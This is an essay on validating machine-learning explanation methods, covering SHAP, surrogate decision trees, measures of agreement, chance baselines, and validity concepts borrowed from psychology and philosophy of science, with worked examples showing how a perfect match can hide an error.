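SHAP divides the product equally between its two factors, so x1 and x2 each have a mean absolute value of 1, and x3 has 0.5. But at the tree's first step, splitting on x1 gives a gain of 0. Whether x1 is +1 or −1, x2 is +1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half, so the product averages 0 in both groups and the variance within each stays at 4.25.

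| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, mean absolute SHAP value | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model A, gain at the root | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Model C, mean absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model C, gain at the root | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A greedy tree fitted to Model C that requires a positive gain for every split will split on x3 and stop, because x1 and x2 still have zero gain in both branches. The only feature in the tree is therefore the one with the lowest SHAP importance. A new method that ranked x3 first would agree with the tree but not with SHAP.

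Both calculations are correct. Gain measures how much a test improves prediction given the tests above it, and x1 does not help predict Model C's output until x2 is known. SHAP also counts the orders in which x2 comes first, where x1 does help. A fidelity check would show that this tree is a poor surrogate, since it explains only 6% of the variance in the model's outputs. If the authors train a tree on labels instead and report only its top splits, readers get no such warning.

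With real data the failure is usually less complete. Random imbalances in the sample give x1 and x2 small positive gains, so an algorithm that requires no minimum gain may split on one of them below the root. The other then has a gain of about 4, and pruning will keep both splits. But x3 is still at the root, and nearly all of the gain from the interaction is assigned to whichever of x1 and x2 is split on second.

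Optimal trees avoid the problem by choosing all the splits together. Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, point out that the best split at one step may be a poor choice once the rest of the tree has grown. With two levels of splits, an optimal tree for Model C would test x1 and x2 and reproduce 94% of the variance.

### Why similar data can produce different trees

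If two features have almost the same gain at the root, a few extra rows can change which one the tree splits on. All the later splits depend on that choice, so the whole tree may change. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, give an example from 930 sarcoma patients. A tree trained on half of the training data had four levels and used five features, but when they retrained it on all of the data, it had two levels and used two features. Some of that change may be an improvement, since the second tree had twice as much data.

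They also divided each of six medical datasets into training and test rows in ten different ways, and counted the distinct features that ranked among the three most important in any tree. If every tree had the same top three, the count would be three. It averaged 7.7 for trees chosen for accuracy and 7.3 for trees chosen for stability. The procedure for choosing stable trees trains many trees and picks one that closely resembles those from an earlier batch of data. It improved stability by 38%, measured by the distance between trees, and lowered predictive performance by about 4.6%, but the top three features varied almost as much. A paper that reports a match with the top splits of one tree should therefore also report how often those splits recur when the tree is refitted.

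CART also tends to select features with many possible cut points. A yes-or-no feature can split the rows in only one way, whereas a blood measurement with 500 distinct values can split them in 499. With more splits to try, CART is more likely to find one that looks good by chance, even when the feature is unrelated to the outcome. Dunn and colleagues tested this by rounding some of their simulated features to between 2 and 20 distinct values. CART then needed more data to stop giving importance to irrelevant features, while optimal trees seemed unaffected.

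Correlated features cause a different distortion. Suppose a model returns a + b, where both features are +1 or −1 equally often and have the same value in 95% of rows. The model treats them identically, and SHAP gives them equal scores under either rule for filling in missing features. In a tree, both have a gain of 3.61 at the root, so the choice between them depends on chance or column order. If the tree splits on a, that split already accounts for most of what b could have contributed, and b's gain at the next level is just 0.19. Pruning may well remove b. The resulting tree would contain only a and reproduce 95% of the variance, which would look like strong evidence that the model depends on a and not on b.

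### The Rashomon effect

Often several models fit the data about equally well. Leo Breiman, one of CART's creators, named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of a killing. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that Breiman illustrated it with feature importance scores, which varied between models that performed equally well. A Rashomon set contains all the models of some class, such as trees with up to four levels, whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's. In the example with a and b, a tree that splits on a and a tree that splits on b both belong to the set.

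Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect prevents statisticians from determining which model generated their data. The effect creates a similar problem when trees trained on the labels are used to check an interpretability method. A tree that splits on feature *a* does not refute a method's finding that a network depends on feature *b*, and a match between the tree and the method shows little if many other equally accurate trees would not have matched.

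One response is to study the whole set. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes earlier work that estimates the Rashomon set and reports the range or distribution of each feature's importance across it. Bertsimas and Digalakis cite a technique by Xin and colleagues (2022) that lists every near-optimal tree. If a feature matters in all of them, any good tree of this kind probably needs it. This tells us more about the data than a single tree can, but a neural network lies outside the set and could still predict well without the feature.

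### Irrelevant features in a tree's own paths

The path that a row takes through a tree can include features that make no difference to its prediction, even though people often treat the path as the explanation. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives the example of a tree for the rule "x1 or x2", where each feature is 0 or 1. The tree tests x1 first, and if x1 is 0, it tests x2. For the input x1 = 0, x2 = 1, the path contains both features, but x2 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x1.

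Removing a node would not help, because the tree needs both tests to compute the rule. A tree must split on some feature first, and that feature then appears on every path, including those where it is irrelevant. For the same input, with all four possible inputs equally likely, SHAP gives x2 a value of 3/8 and x1 a value of −1/8. The tree splits on x1 first, SHAP ranks x2 first for this input, and the logical analysis excludes x1.

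Izza and colleagues also prove that the number of unnecessary features on a path can grow without limit. In a tree for the rule "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or ...", some paths contain every feature when two would be enough to guarantee the output. They then counted redundant paths, those with at least one unnecessary feature, in trees trained on public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in shallow trees from the company Interpretable AI, and 46.9% were redundant in trees from ITI, an older algorithm run with pruning. On a spam dataset, redundant paths covered 98% of all possible inputs to the ITI tree.

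*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), by the same team, examined 24 example trees from textbooks and papers and found redundant paths in every one. It also found redundant paths in optimal trees, so better training does not solve the problem. The team's algorithm removes the unnecessary features in a fraction of a second, using the same strict definition of relevance that Huang and Marques-Silva used against SHAP. The shortened path is clearly a better reference for the features that determined a prediction, though a reader who wants a record of the tests the tree performed needs the full path.

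### Can trees find the relevant features?

Dunn and colleagues compared CART, optimal trees, XGBoost's own importance scores and SHAP values for XGBoost on simulated data. All three authors work at Interpretable AI, which offers software based on optimal trees, so they had a commercial interest in the result. In their first experiment, a tree with three splits, plus random noise, generated the outcomes. Three other features had no connection with the outcome. The table shows the average share of importance that each method assigned over 2,000 repetitions, with 5,000 rows and the lower of two noise levels.

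| | Intended answer | Optimal tree | CART | XGBoost | SHAP on XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at the root | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| First feature on level two | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Second feature on level two | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Three irrelevant features together | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

With more noise, the share that SHAP assigned to the irrelevant features rose to 0.32. In a second experiment with randomly generated trees, optimal trees again gave the least importance to irrelevant features, and SHAP needed the most data to reduce their share. Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost, with or without SHAP, is ineffective for selecting features.

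The design favours trees in two ways. The data came from a tree, which CART and optimal trees can represent exactly. The intended answer of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 is also expressed in shares of variance reduction, the scale that the trees use. Even if XGBoost had learned the generating tree perfectly, exact SHAP values would have given shares of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17 (leaving aside some missing and rounded values), and SHAP would have seemed wrong.

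The 20% that SHAP assigned to irrelevant features is a problem for anyone using SHAP to choose columns. But SHAP may still have described XGBoost correctly, since an ensemble that has fitted noise does depend on irrelevant features, as the forests that Harris and Grzes studied did. XGBoost's own scores make this dependence look smaller, at 3%, partly because gain is on a squared scale, as in Model A. The trees were better at recovering the pattern in the data, but testing whether SHAP was right about the ensemble would have required comparing SHAP's scores with what the ensemble used.

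## How agreement is scored and what a perfect score leaves open

Whether a new method appears to match SHAP or a tree can depend heavily on how researchers score the agreement.

### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their six measures on interviews with 25 data scientists at three American companies who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 88% almost always ran several methods on the same prediction. Asked what counts as a disagreement, 84% called the set of top features the most critical information, 76% mentioned the sign of a feature's contribution, 72% the order of the top features, and 64% the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. Nearly all (96%) thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared directly, so the measures use only ranks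 and signs.

Suppose two methods, P and Q, explain why a model approved a loan. A feature's rank depends on the size of its score, regardless of sign.

| Feature | Score from P | Rank | Score from Q | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.9 | 1 | −0.4 | 3 |
| Debt | −0.7 | 2 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Savings | +0.5 | 3 | +0.6 | 2 |
| Age | +0.3 | 4 | +0.3 | 4 |
| Years in job | +0.2 | 5 | +0.2 | 5 |
| Number of cards | −0.1 | 6 | −0.1 | 6 |

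The first four measures in the next table use only the top k features, with k = 3 here, and the others use all six. Many papers use Kendall's tau alongside or instead of Spearman's rho.

| Measure | Definition | P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Features in both lists at the same rank, divided by k | 0.00 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both lists with the same sign, divided by k | 0.67 |
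| Signed rank agreement | Features in both lists with the same rank and sign, divided by k | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features | 0.83 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.87 |
| Kendall's tau | (Pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs | 0.73 |

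The formulas for Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau assume no ties. P and Q agree perfectly on the first measure and not at all on the second. A paper could truthfully report "100% overlap in the top three features" even though the methods disagree about which feature matters most and whether income helped or hurt the application.

Which of two matches is closer can also depend on the measure. Suppose a third method has the same top three as P, in the same order, but reverses the last three. Its rank agreement with P is 1, compared with 0 for Q, but its Spearman correlation is 0.77, compared with 0.83 for Q. Spearman's formula gives a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top.

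Krishna and colleagues also tried a version of rank agreement that gives partial credit when a feature appears in both lists at different ranks, and it gives P and Q a score of 0.56. Some papers use Pearson's correlation on the raw scores instead. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) shows two explanations with a Spearman correlation of 1 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83. The sizes of the scores are identical, so the ranks match perfectly, but the signs differ, which affects only Pearson's correlation.

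### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six explanation methods on four datasets, two of them tables. One table describes 4,937 defendants with seven features, and the models predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, rates each defendant as high or low risk. The other describes 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features. The methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. They ran all six methods on a logistic regression and a neural network. They ran only LIME and Kernel SHAP on two tree ensembles, because tree ensembles have no usable gradients.

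For the neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. In those cases, features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German data than on the COMPAS data, and at least as strong for the neural network as for the logistic regression. *Order in the Court* (2021), which used language tasks, also found little agreement between methods in most cases.

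Among the gradient-based methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients. But each method in the first pair consistently disagreed with each method in the second. Model A illustrates one possible reason. For the input (+1, −1, +1), the gradient is (3, 2, 1), while gradient times input gives (3, −2, 1), the same as the SHAP values. Both explanations are correct, but their sign agreement is only 2/3.

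In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from industry, compared pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. When they preferred one, the most common reasons were that its method had a better theory or paper behind it (33%), that it matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data (23%). Only the second reason concerns the explanation itself, and choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

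Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on rules of thumb such as a favourite method, five had no clear way of deciding, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. A metric may not resolve the conflict either, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared measures of faithfulness for explanations of tabular classifiers and found that these also disagree.

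### Agreement by chance

Even random rankings agree to some extent. If two methods rank d features at random and independently, the probability that their top-three lists share exactly m features is

P(m) = C(3, m) × C(d − 3, 3 − m) / C(d, 3),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With six features, there are 20 possible top threes. Nine of them share two features with a given top three, and one shares all three, so the probability of sharing at least two is 10/20. With ten features, it is (21 + 1)/120.

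| Number of features | At least two of the top three shared | All three shared |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 0.09% |

Two rankings are expected to share more of their top features by chance when the top lists cover a larger fraction of all the features. TabNet and SHAP shared three of their top five features on the census data, which has twelve features, but random rankings would share at least three in 31% of cases. The rank correlation of about 0.64 is stronger evidence of a real relationship, since random rankings of twelve features reach a correlation that high in under 2% of cases. In the stroke study by Nohara and colleagues, SHAP and gain shared 18 of their top 20 features out of 1,714, while random rankings would share fewer than one on average.

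The score expected by chance depends on the measure. Random rankings average k/d on feature agreement, 1/d on rank agreement, 1/2 on pairwise rank agreement and 0 on the two correlations. For COMPAS, using the top five of seven features, Krishna and colleagues report slightly higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures. Random rankings would produce much the same pattern. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.14 on rank agreement.

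Schwarzschild and colleagues used a chance baseline in one experiment. They added columns of random numbers to a dataset and counted how often an explanation placed at least one of them among its top five features. For LIME on an ordinary neural network, this happened 11.8% of the time, which would be hard to judge without knowing that it happens over 98% of the time with random rankings.

A score above chance shows that the match between two rankings is not a coincidence, but the rankings could match because both methods picked up the same correlations in the data.

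### Scoring the splits of a tree

All of these measures assume that each explanation gives every feature a score, but a decision tree's splits don't rank features this way. The same feature can appear several times at different depths, and pruning usually removes many features. Two features on the same level but in different branches have no natural order.

Researchers can rank a decision tree's features by first appearance, number of splits or total gain, and these may give different orders. They also need a rule for features the tree doesn't use. If a pruned tree uses 3 of 20 features, the other 17 tie for last place, and a rank correlation then depends partly on how it treats ties. Researchers usually handle this by comparing only the top features, but this limits the score a small tree can get. A tree with two levels of splits has at most three splits, so it can share at most three features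 with a SHAP top five, and its feature agreement cannot exceed 0.6.

If researchers choose the tree's size, the length of the list and the measure after seeing the results, they can often find a combination that looks like a match. A reported match is more convincing if the researchers fixed these choices beforehand, or if it holds across several combinations.

### Model B, where a perfect match hides an error

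Even a perfect score on a sensible measure can support a wrong explanation. Suppose a neural network computes

Model B = 3x1 + 2x2 + 4x1x2 + x3,

and a new method claims to recover the network's formula. The method misses the interaction and reports Model A, 3x1 + 2x2 + x3. To validate it, its developers compare the ranking implied by their formula (x1, x2, x3) with a SHAP summary ranking and a surrogate tree, both computed correctly for the network.

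The SHAP values come first. All three features average 0 and are independent. If x1 becomes known before x2, the expected output changes by 3x1, because the interaction still averages 0. If x1 becomes known after x2, the change is 3x1 + 4x1x2. Each case covers half of the orders, and x3 makes no difference to either, so the SHAP value of x1 is the average of the two changes:

φ₁ = 3x1 + 2x1x2.

By the same reasoning, φ₂ = 2x2 + 2x1x2 and φ₃ = x3. The next table lists the outputs and SHAP values for each combination of x1 and x2. The outputs leave out the x3 term, which adds +1 or −1 in both models.

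| x1 | x2 | Model A output | Model B output | φ₁ in Model B | φ₂ in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The mean absolute SHAP value of x1 in Model B is (5 + 1 + 5 + 1)/4 = 3. For x2 it is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2, and for x3 it is 1. Model A has the same scores, so even a bar chart with numbers would be identical for the two models.

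The tree gives the same result. At the root, splitting on x1 produces two groups with average outputs of 3 and −3, for a gain of 9. The gains for x2 and x3 are 4 and 1. These are also the root gains in Model A, since the interaction averages out of every single split, as it did in Model C. The tree therefore tests x1 first. Within the two groups, Model B becomes

x1 = +1: 3 + 6x2 + x3

x1 = −1: −3 − 2x2 + x3.

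In the first group, the gain is 36 for x2 and 1 for x3. In the second, it is 4 for x2 and 1 for x3, so the tree tests x2 next in both groups, as Model A's tree does. Any pruning penalty between 1/4 and 2 removes the x3 splits from both models' trees and keeps the rest. The pruned tree for Model B also has high fidelity, reproducing 29/30, or 97%, of the variance in the network's outputs.

The new method passes both parts of the check. Its ranking matches the SHAP summary ranking, scoring 1 on feature agreement, rank agreement, both correlations and pairwise rank agreement, and its top two features match the tree's splits. But its formula is wrong about the effect of x2 in half of all rows. When x1 = −1, raising x2 from −1 to +1 raises the output of Model A from −5 to −1 but lowers the output of Model B from −1 to −5. Someone who relied on the formula to increase the network's output for such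 a row would decrease it instead. Changing x2 in one of these rows and running the network again would show the error.

The example works for a range of coefficients on x1x2. The mean absolute SHAP values remain 3, 2 and 1 for any coefficient from −4 to 4. The tree's splits also stay the same whenever the coefficient's absolute value is below 1 or above 3, and the effect of x2 reverses in half of the rows whenever that value is above 2.

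Fuller versions of the same outputs would reveal the error. In a SHAP dot plot, the dots for x2 would lie at −2 and +2 for Model A, but at −4, 0 and +4 for Model B. The dots at 0 would include both high and low values of x2, which suggests an interaction. The plot could still mislead a reader about the rows where x1 = −1, because the SHAP value of x2 is 0 in all of them even though x2 affects the output. Learning that x2 = +1 raises the expected output by 2 if x1 is unknown and lowers it by 2 if x1 is known to be −1, and SHAP averages these two effects to 0.

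The tree's leaf values show the reversal. Where x1 = −1, the leaves for low and high x2 contain −5 and −1 in Model A, and −1 and −5 in Model B. The total gains also differ. In Model B, x2 has a total gain of ½ × 4 + ½ × 36 = 20, compared with 9 for x1, so x2 ranks first by total gain. A paper that reports only the names of the features in the top splits omits both the leaf values and the gains.

Comparing the methods row by row would also help. In Model B, the features' local SHAP values do not follow the order x1, x2, x3 in three of the four combinations of x1 and x2, but averaging hides this. Krishna and colleagues score each prediction separately and then average the scores, which would catch the mismatch. Comparing two summary rankings would miss it because the rankings are based on attributions that have already been averaged.

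### What a disagreement can reveal

Agreement between methods can conceal interactions between features, but interactions can also cause disagreement, which is then useful. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, study a model with five independent features, x0 to x4, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model returns x0 if x1 is at least 0, and x2 otherwise. It never uses x3 or x4.

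The comparison is between SHAP and two older methods. Partial dependence sets one feature to a chosen value, averages the model's output over the data for the other features, and measures how much this average varies as the chosen value changes. Permutation importance replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and measures how much the output changes.

Splitting the model's output into parts for single features, pairs and larger groups, as Ferrere and colleagues do, shows how partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance are related. Partial dependence counts only a feature's own part. SHAP adds an equal share of each interaction involving the feature, while permutation importance adds the whole interaction. If a model has no interactions, the three methods agree exactly.

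In this model, x0 and x2 each have an effect of their own (x0/2 and x2/2), but x1 acts only through its interactions with them. The global scores below come from the formulas of Laberge and colleagues, which use mean squares where SHAP's software uses mean absolute values.

| Feature | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| x1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
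| x2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| x3 and x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature x1 ranks tied for first, third or tied for last depending on the method, and none of these scores is wrong. Varying x1 alone has no effect on the average output, but changing it in a particular row usually changes that row's output. The gap between permutation importance and partial dependence measures how much x1 interacts with other features, but someone who saw only that the two methods disagreed might reject one of them.

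The team's remedy is to explain the model separately in different regions. Their algorithm divides the data with a tree, choosing each split to minimise the model's interactions within the resulting groups. Here it splits at x1 = 0.02, very close to the true switching point of 0, so the split itself shows the role of x1. The model is almost exactly x0 on one side and almost exactly x2 on the other, and the three methods agree strongly in both regions. The approach also increased agreement for random forests and boosted trees on six real datasets. The higher agreement is partly a result of the algorithm's design, since it looks for regions with few interactions and interactions make these methods disagree. The regions are still informative because they show where the model's behaviour changes.

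Laberge and colleagues go further and argue that the three methods are trustworthy only when they agree. For this purpose they measure agreement by the numerical difference between scores, and Model B shows why rankings would not be enough. Their formulas give x1, x2 and x3 global scores of 9, 4 and 1 for partial dependence, 13, 8 and 1 for SHAP, and 25, 20 and 1 for permutation importance. The three methods rank the features identically, but the differences between their scores reveal a strong interaction. Splitting Model B at x1 would produce the two simple formulas above, in which x2 has opposite effects.

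Because agreement depends on the model, developers can also raise it by changing the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks on three tabular datasets, adding a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between two gradient-based methods. On Californian housing data, pairwise rank agreement between those two methods rose from 87% to 96% on test rows. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not target, also rose, from 56% to 79%, where chance agreement is 50%. On another dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

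The networks also became closer to linear, which fits the idea that simpler models produce fewer conflicts. But penalising large weights made other networks similarly close to linear and barely improved agreement, so linearity was not the whole reason. The explanation methods were the same before and after training, so the higher scores came from a change in the networks and are not evidence that SmoothGrad or LIME had become more accurate.

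## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks to make explanation methods agree more, and the agreement scores rose although the methods stayed the same. Two methods may agree because both are right or for other reasons, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Psychologists were working on this problem long before explainable AI existed, because they too have to validate measures of things they cannot observe directly.

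### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have no direct way to measure how assertive a person is, so they check a new assertiveness questionnaire against other measures, such as ratings by colleagues. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new measure needs both convergent validity, meaning that it agrees with independent measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity, meaning that it does not agree too closely with measures of different traits.

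Discriminant validity matters because a score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1937 study that used an activity wheel to measure both hunger and thirst in animals. The two scores correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each score correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). The scores apparently depended more on the wheel than on hunger or thirst.

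They also treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical methods shows only that a result is repeatable, which psychologists call reliability. Agreement is evidence of validity when the methods are as different as possible. By this standard, a match between two algorithms that compute the same SHAP values tests reliability.

Their multitrait-multimethod table contains the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. They read it with four criteria:

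1. Different methods should agree substantially about the same trait.
2. That agreement should be higher than the agreement between different methods measuring different traits.
3. It should also be higher than the agreement between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The first criterion tests convergent validity, and the other three test discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found few complete tables in the literature. Many studies measured only one trait by two methods, and Campbell and Fiske warned that such partial tables tend to hide how poor the measures are. The usual check against SHAP also gives only a partial table, because it applies two methods to one model, which takes the place of the trait.

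A fuller table for explanation methods needs at least two models that depend on different features. Suppose developers train network 1 on data about loan applicants. They then shuffle the columns that matter most to it, so those columns carry no information, and train network 2 on the altered data. A correct method should rank the features of the two networks differently. The developers run SHAP and a new method on both networks and compute the rank correlation between each pair of rankings. The hypothetical numbers below show two possible results.

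| Rankings compared | What they share | Both methods track the model | Both methods share a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method on network 1, SHAP on network 1 | Model | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| New method on network 2, SHAP on network 2 | Model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New method on networks 1 and 2 | Method | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| SHAP on networks 1 and 2 | Method | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| New method on network 1, SHAP on network 2 | Neither | 0.10 | 0.80 |
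| New method on network 2, SHAP on network 1 | Neither | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The usual check would report only the top row, where the correlation is 0.85 in both cases. If both methods track the model, their rankings agree when they explain the same network and hardly agree when they explain different networks, which meets the first three criteria. If they share a bias, the new method's ranking for network 2 matches SHAP's ranking for network 1 at 0.85, although the two networks depend on different features. Something other than the networks must be producing that match. For example, both methods might rank columns with many distinct values higher.

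The fourth criterion cannot be applied here, because two models form only one pair and a pattern needs at least three pairs. Campbell and Fiske also point out that researchers can show that a measure differs from the other traits in the table, but not from every other trait. So a method that distinguishes these two networks might still confuse others.

### The case for agreement

Agreement can be strong evidence when methods fail in different ways. Scientists call a result robust when they reach it by several routes, a practice that *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) traces back to Aristotle. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins summarized the idea as "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every method simplifies, but if the simplifications are unrelated, the methods are unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

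Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply this reasoning to explanation methods. SHAP, LIME and gradient heatmaps are prone to different errors, so a result common to all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one. They accept that all the methods might agree on a wrong explanation, so they ask for both explanatory robustness (ER), which concerns agreement between methods, and explanation method robustness (EMR), which concerns each method on its own.

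The table gives their conditions for explanations of whole models, in slightly simplified notation. M and N are explanation methods, f and g are models, D is a distance between models, and d is a distance between explanations. The function φ converts N's output into a form comparable with M's, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The tolerances γ and ε depend on the context.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
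|---|---|---|
| ER-1 | Two methods explain the same model similarly | d(M(f), φ(N(f))) < ε₁ |
| ER-2 | Two methods do not match when they explain clearly different models | If D(f, g) > γ₁, then d(M(f), φ(N(g))) > ε₂ |
| EMR-1 | One method explains similar models similarly | If D(f, g) < γ₂, then d(M(f), M(g)) < ε₃ |
| EMR-2 | One method explains clearly different models differently | If D(f, g) > γ₃, then d(M(f), M(g)) > ε₄ |

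Similar conditions apply to explanations of single predictions. Because different models can sometimes have the same correct explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer weaker versions of ER-2 and EMR-2, which allow exceptions with a small probability. They want researchers to establish EMR for each method before comparing methods.

These conditions could have exposed the faulty method in the Model B example. Suppose one network computes Model A and another computes Model B. Their outputs differ by 4 on every input, but their global SHAP scores are the same. The faulty method reports Model A's formula for both networks. The rankings match on each network, so ER-1 holds, but ER-2 and EMR-2 fail. The developers would have missed these failures if they had tested only the network that computes Model B.

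For D, Schuster and Boge suggest measuring how far the models' outputs diverge, though they say some cases may need a measure that accounts for the architecture. If D uses only outputs, two programs that double a number in different ways count as identical, and a method that correctly reported the difference between them would violate EMR-1.

An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be wrong. Two methods that both reversed the true ranking for every model would agree with each other, treat similar models similarly and give different rankings to different models. Schuster and Boge say that consistency does not ensure correctness. They cite studies in which failing a condition gave reason to distrust an explanation, such as an example from Rudin in which nearly identical heatmaps accompany two very different predictions. But how strongly meeting the conditions is associated with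 correctness "remains to be determined by future empirical work", which they suggest doing on benchmarks with a known correct explanation. They also claim that consistency is in general the only way to increase trust, because the right answer is usually unknown. That claim is hard to reconcile with the benchmarks they propose, at least for models that have such benchmarks.

### How much a match raises the probability

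Bayes' rule gives the probability that a new method is correct after it has matched SHAP:

Pr(correct, given a match) = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

Here p is the probability, before the check, that the method is correct, a is how often correct methods match SHAP, and b is how often wrong methods match it. Suppose p is 50% and a is 80%. The value of a is below 100% because SHAP may contain numerical errors or measure something slightly different from the new method.

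If wrong methods match SHAP only 10% of the time, a match raises the probability that the method is right to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89. If they match it 60% of the time, the probability rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.57.

| How often wrong methods match SHAP | Probability after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

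Papers that report a match rarely discuss b, the chance that a wrong method would also match, although the calculation depends on it as much as on a. Chance alone can make b large. With six features, random rankings share at least two of their top three half the time, so if developers count that as a match, b is at least roughly 50% even for methods that produce noise. On a dataset where only two features carry information, a method that uses only correlations in the data, not the model, will match SHAP nearly every time. And if developers keep revising a method until it matches SHAP, b approaches 100%, because they will revise a wrong method until it matches too.

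The value of a match depends on what the new method is meant to find. Suppose it is meant to rank features by whether they help guarantee a prediction. Exact Shapley values can get this ranking wrong, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* warns that they may lead people to look at the wrong causes of a prediction. In such cases a correct method would disagree with SHAP, so a match would show that the new method was wrong.

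Developers often add a second comparison, such as a surrogate tree. After a match with SHAP, the probability that the method is correct is 0.89. How much a match with the tree changes this depends on how often the tree agrees with correct and wrong methods that have already matched SHAP. If the tree's errors are unrelated to SHAP's, it again matches 80% of correct methods and 10% of wrong ones, and the probability rises to 0.98. But if the tree and SHAP make mostly the same errors, the tree might match 95% of the correct methods that matched SHAP and 90% of the wrong ones. A match with the tree then multiplies the odds that the method is correct by only 95/90, and the probability stays at 0.89 after rounding. A paper could therefore report two matches but have little more evidence than one match provides.

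### What makes two methods independent

Philosophers of science disagree about what kind of independence a robustness argument needs. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Menon distinguishes two kinds. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. Probabilistic independence concerns how likely the results are to occur together, as in the calculation above. Menon argues that ontic independence is not enough, though many people assume it is.

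SHAP and a decision tree use very different calculations, but in Model B the interaction averages out of both the global SHAP scores and the tree's first split, so neither ranking shows it.

Schupbach finds the usual formal definitions of diverse evidence unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. With an explanatory approach, developers can ask what else could have produced the match and whether a further comparison would rule it out. If both methods might reflect correlations in the data, another ranking computed from the same data won't help much, but a second model trained on that data and dependent on different features would help more.

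A related dispute is about whether agreement counts as evidence when theoretical models share some core assumptions but differ in others. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that a well-known defence of robustness analysis by Kuorikoski and colleagues (2010) requires a form of probabilistic independence that such models cannot have. She also considers a revised defence and finds it unsound in most cases, if not all. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts her criticism but replies that agreement without independence can still increase confidence a little, though high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. Applied to explanation methods, this reply would let a developer call a match with SHAP mildly encouraging, but papers usually mean more than that by "validated".

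### Errors that SHAP, trees and a new method can share

The most obvious source of error that the methods share is the data. SHAP, a surrogate tree and the new method usually all use the same rows. If a hospital collected those rows and recorded one test only for its sickest patients, all three methods may rank that test highly. The ranking could describe the model accurately and still mislead a doctor about the disease.

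All three methods also describe the model in terms of the same columns. For example, a network might depend on the change in blood pressure between two visits, each recorded in its own column. SHAP would then divide the credit between the two columns, and a tree would split on one or both. A new method that returns a list of columns will match them easily, but none of the lists shows that the network uses the difference.

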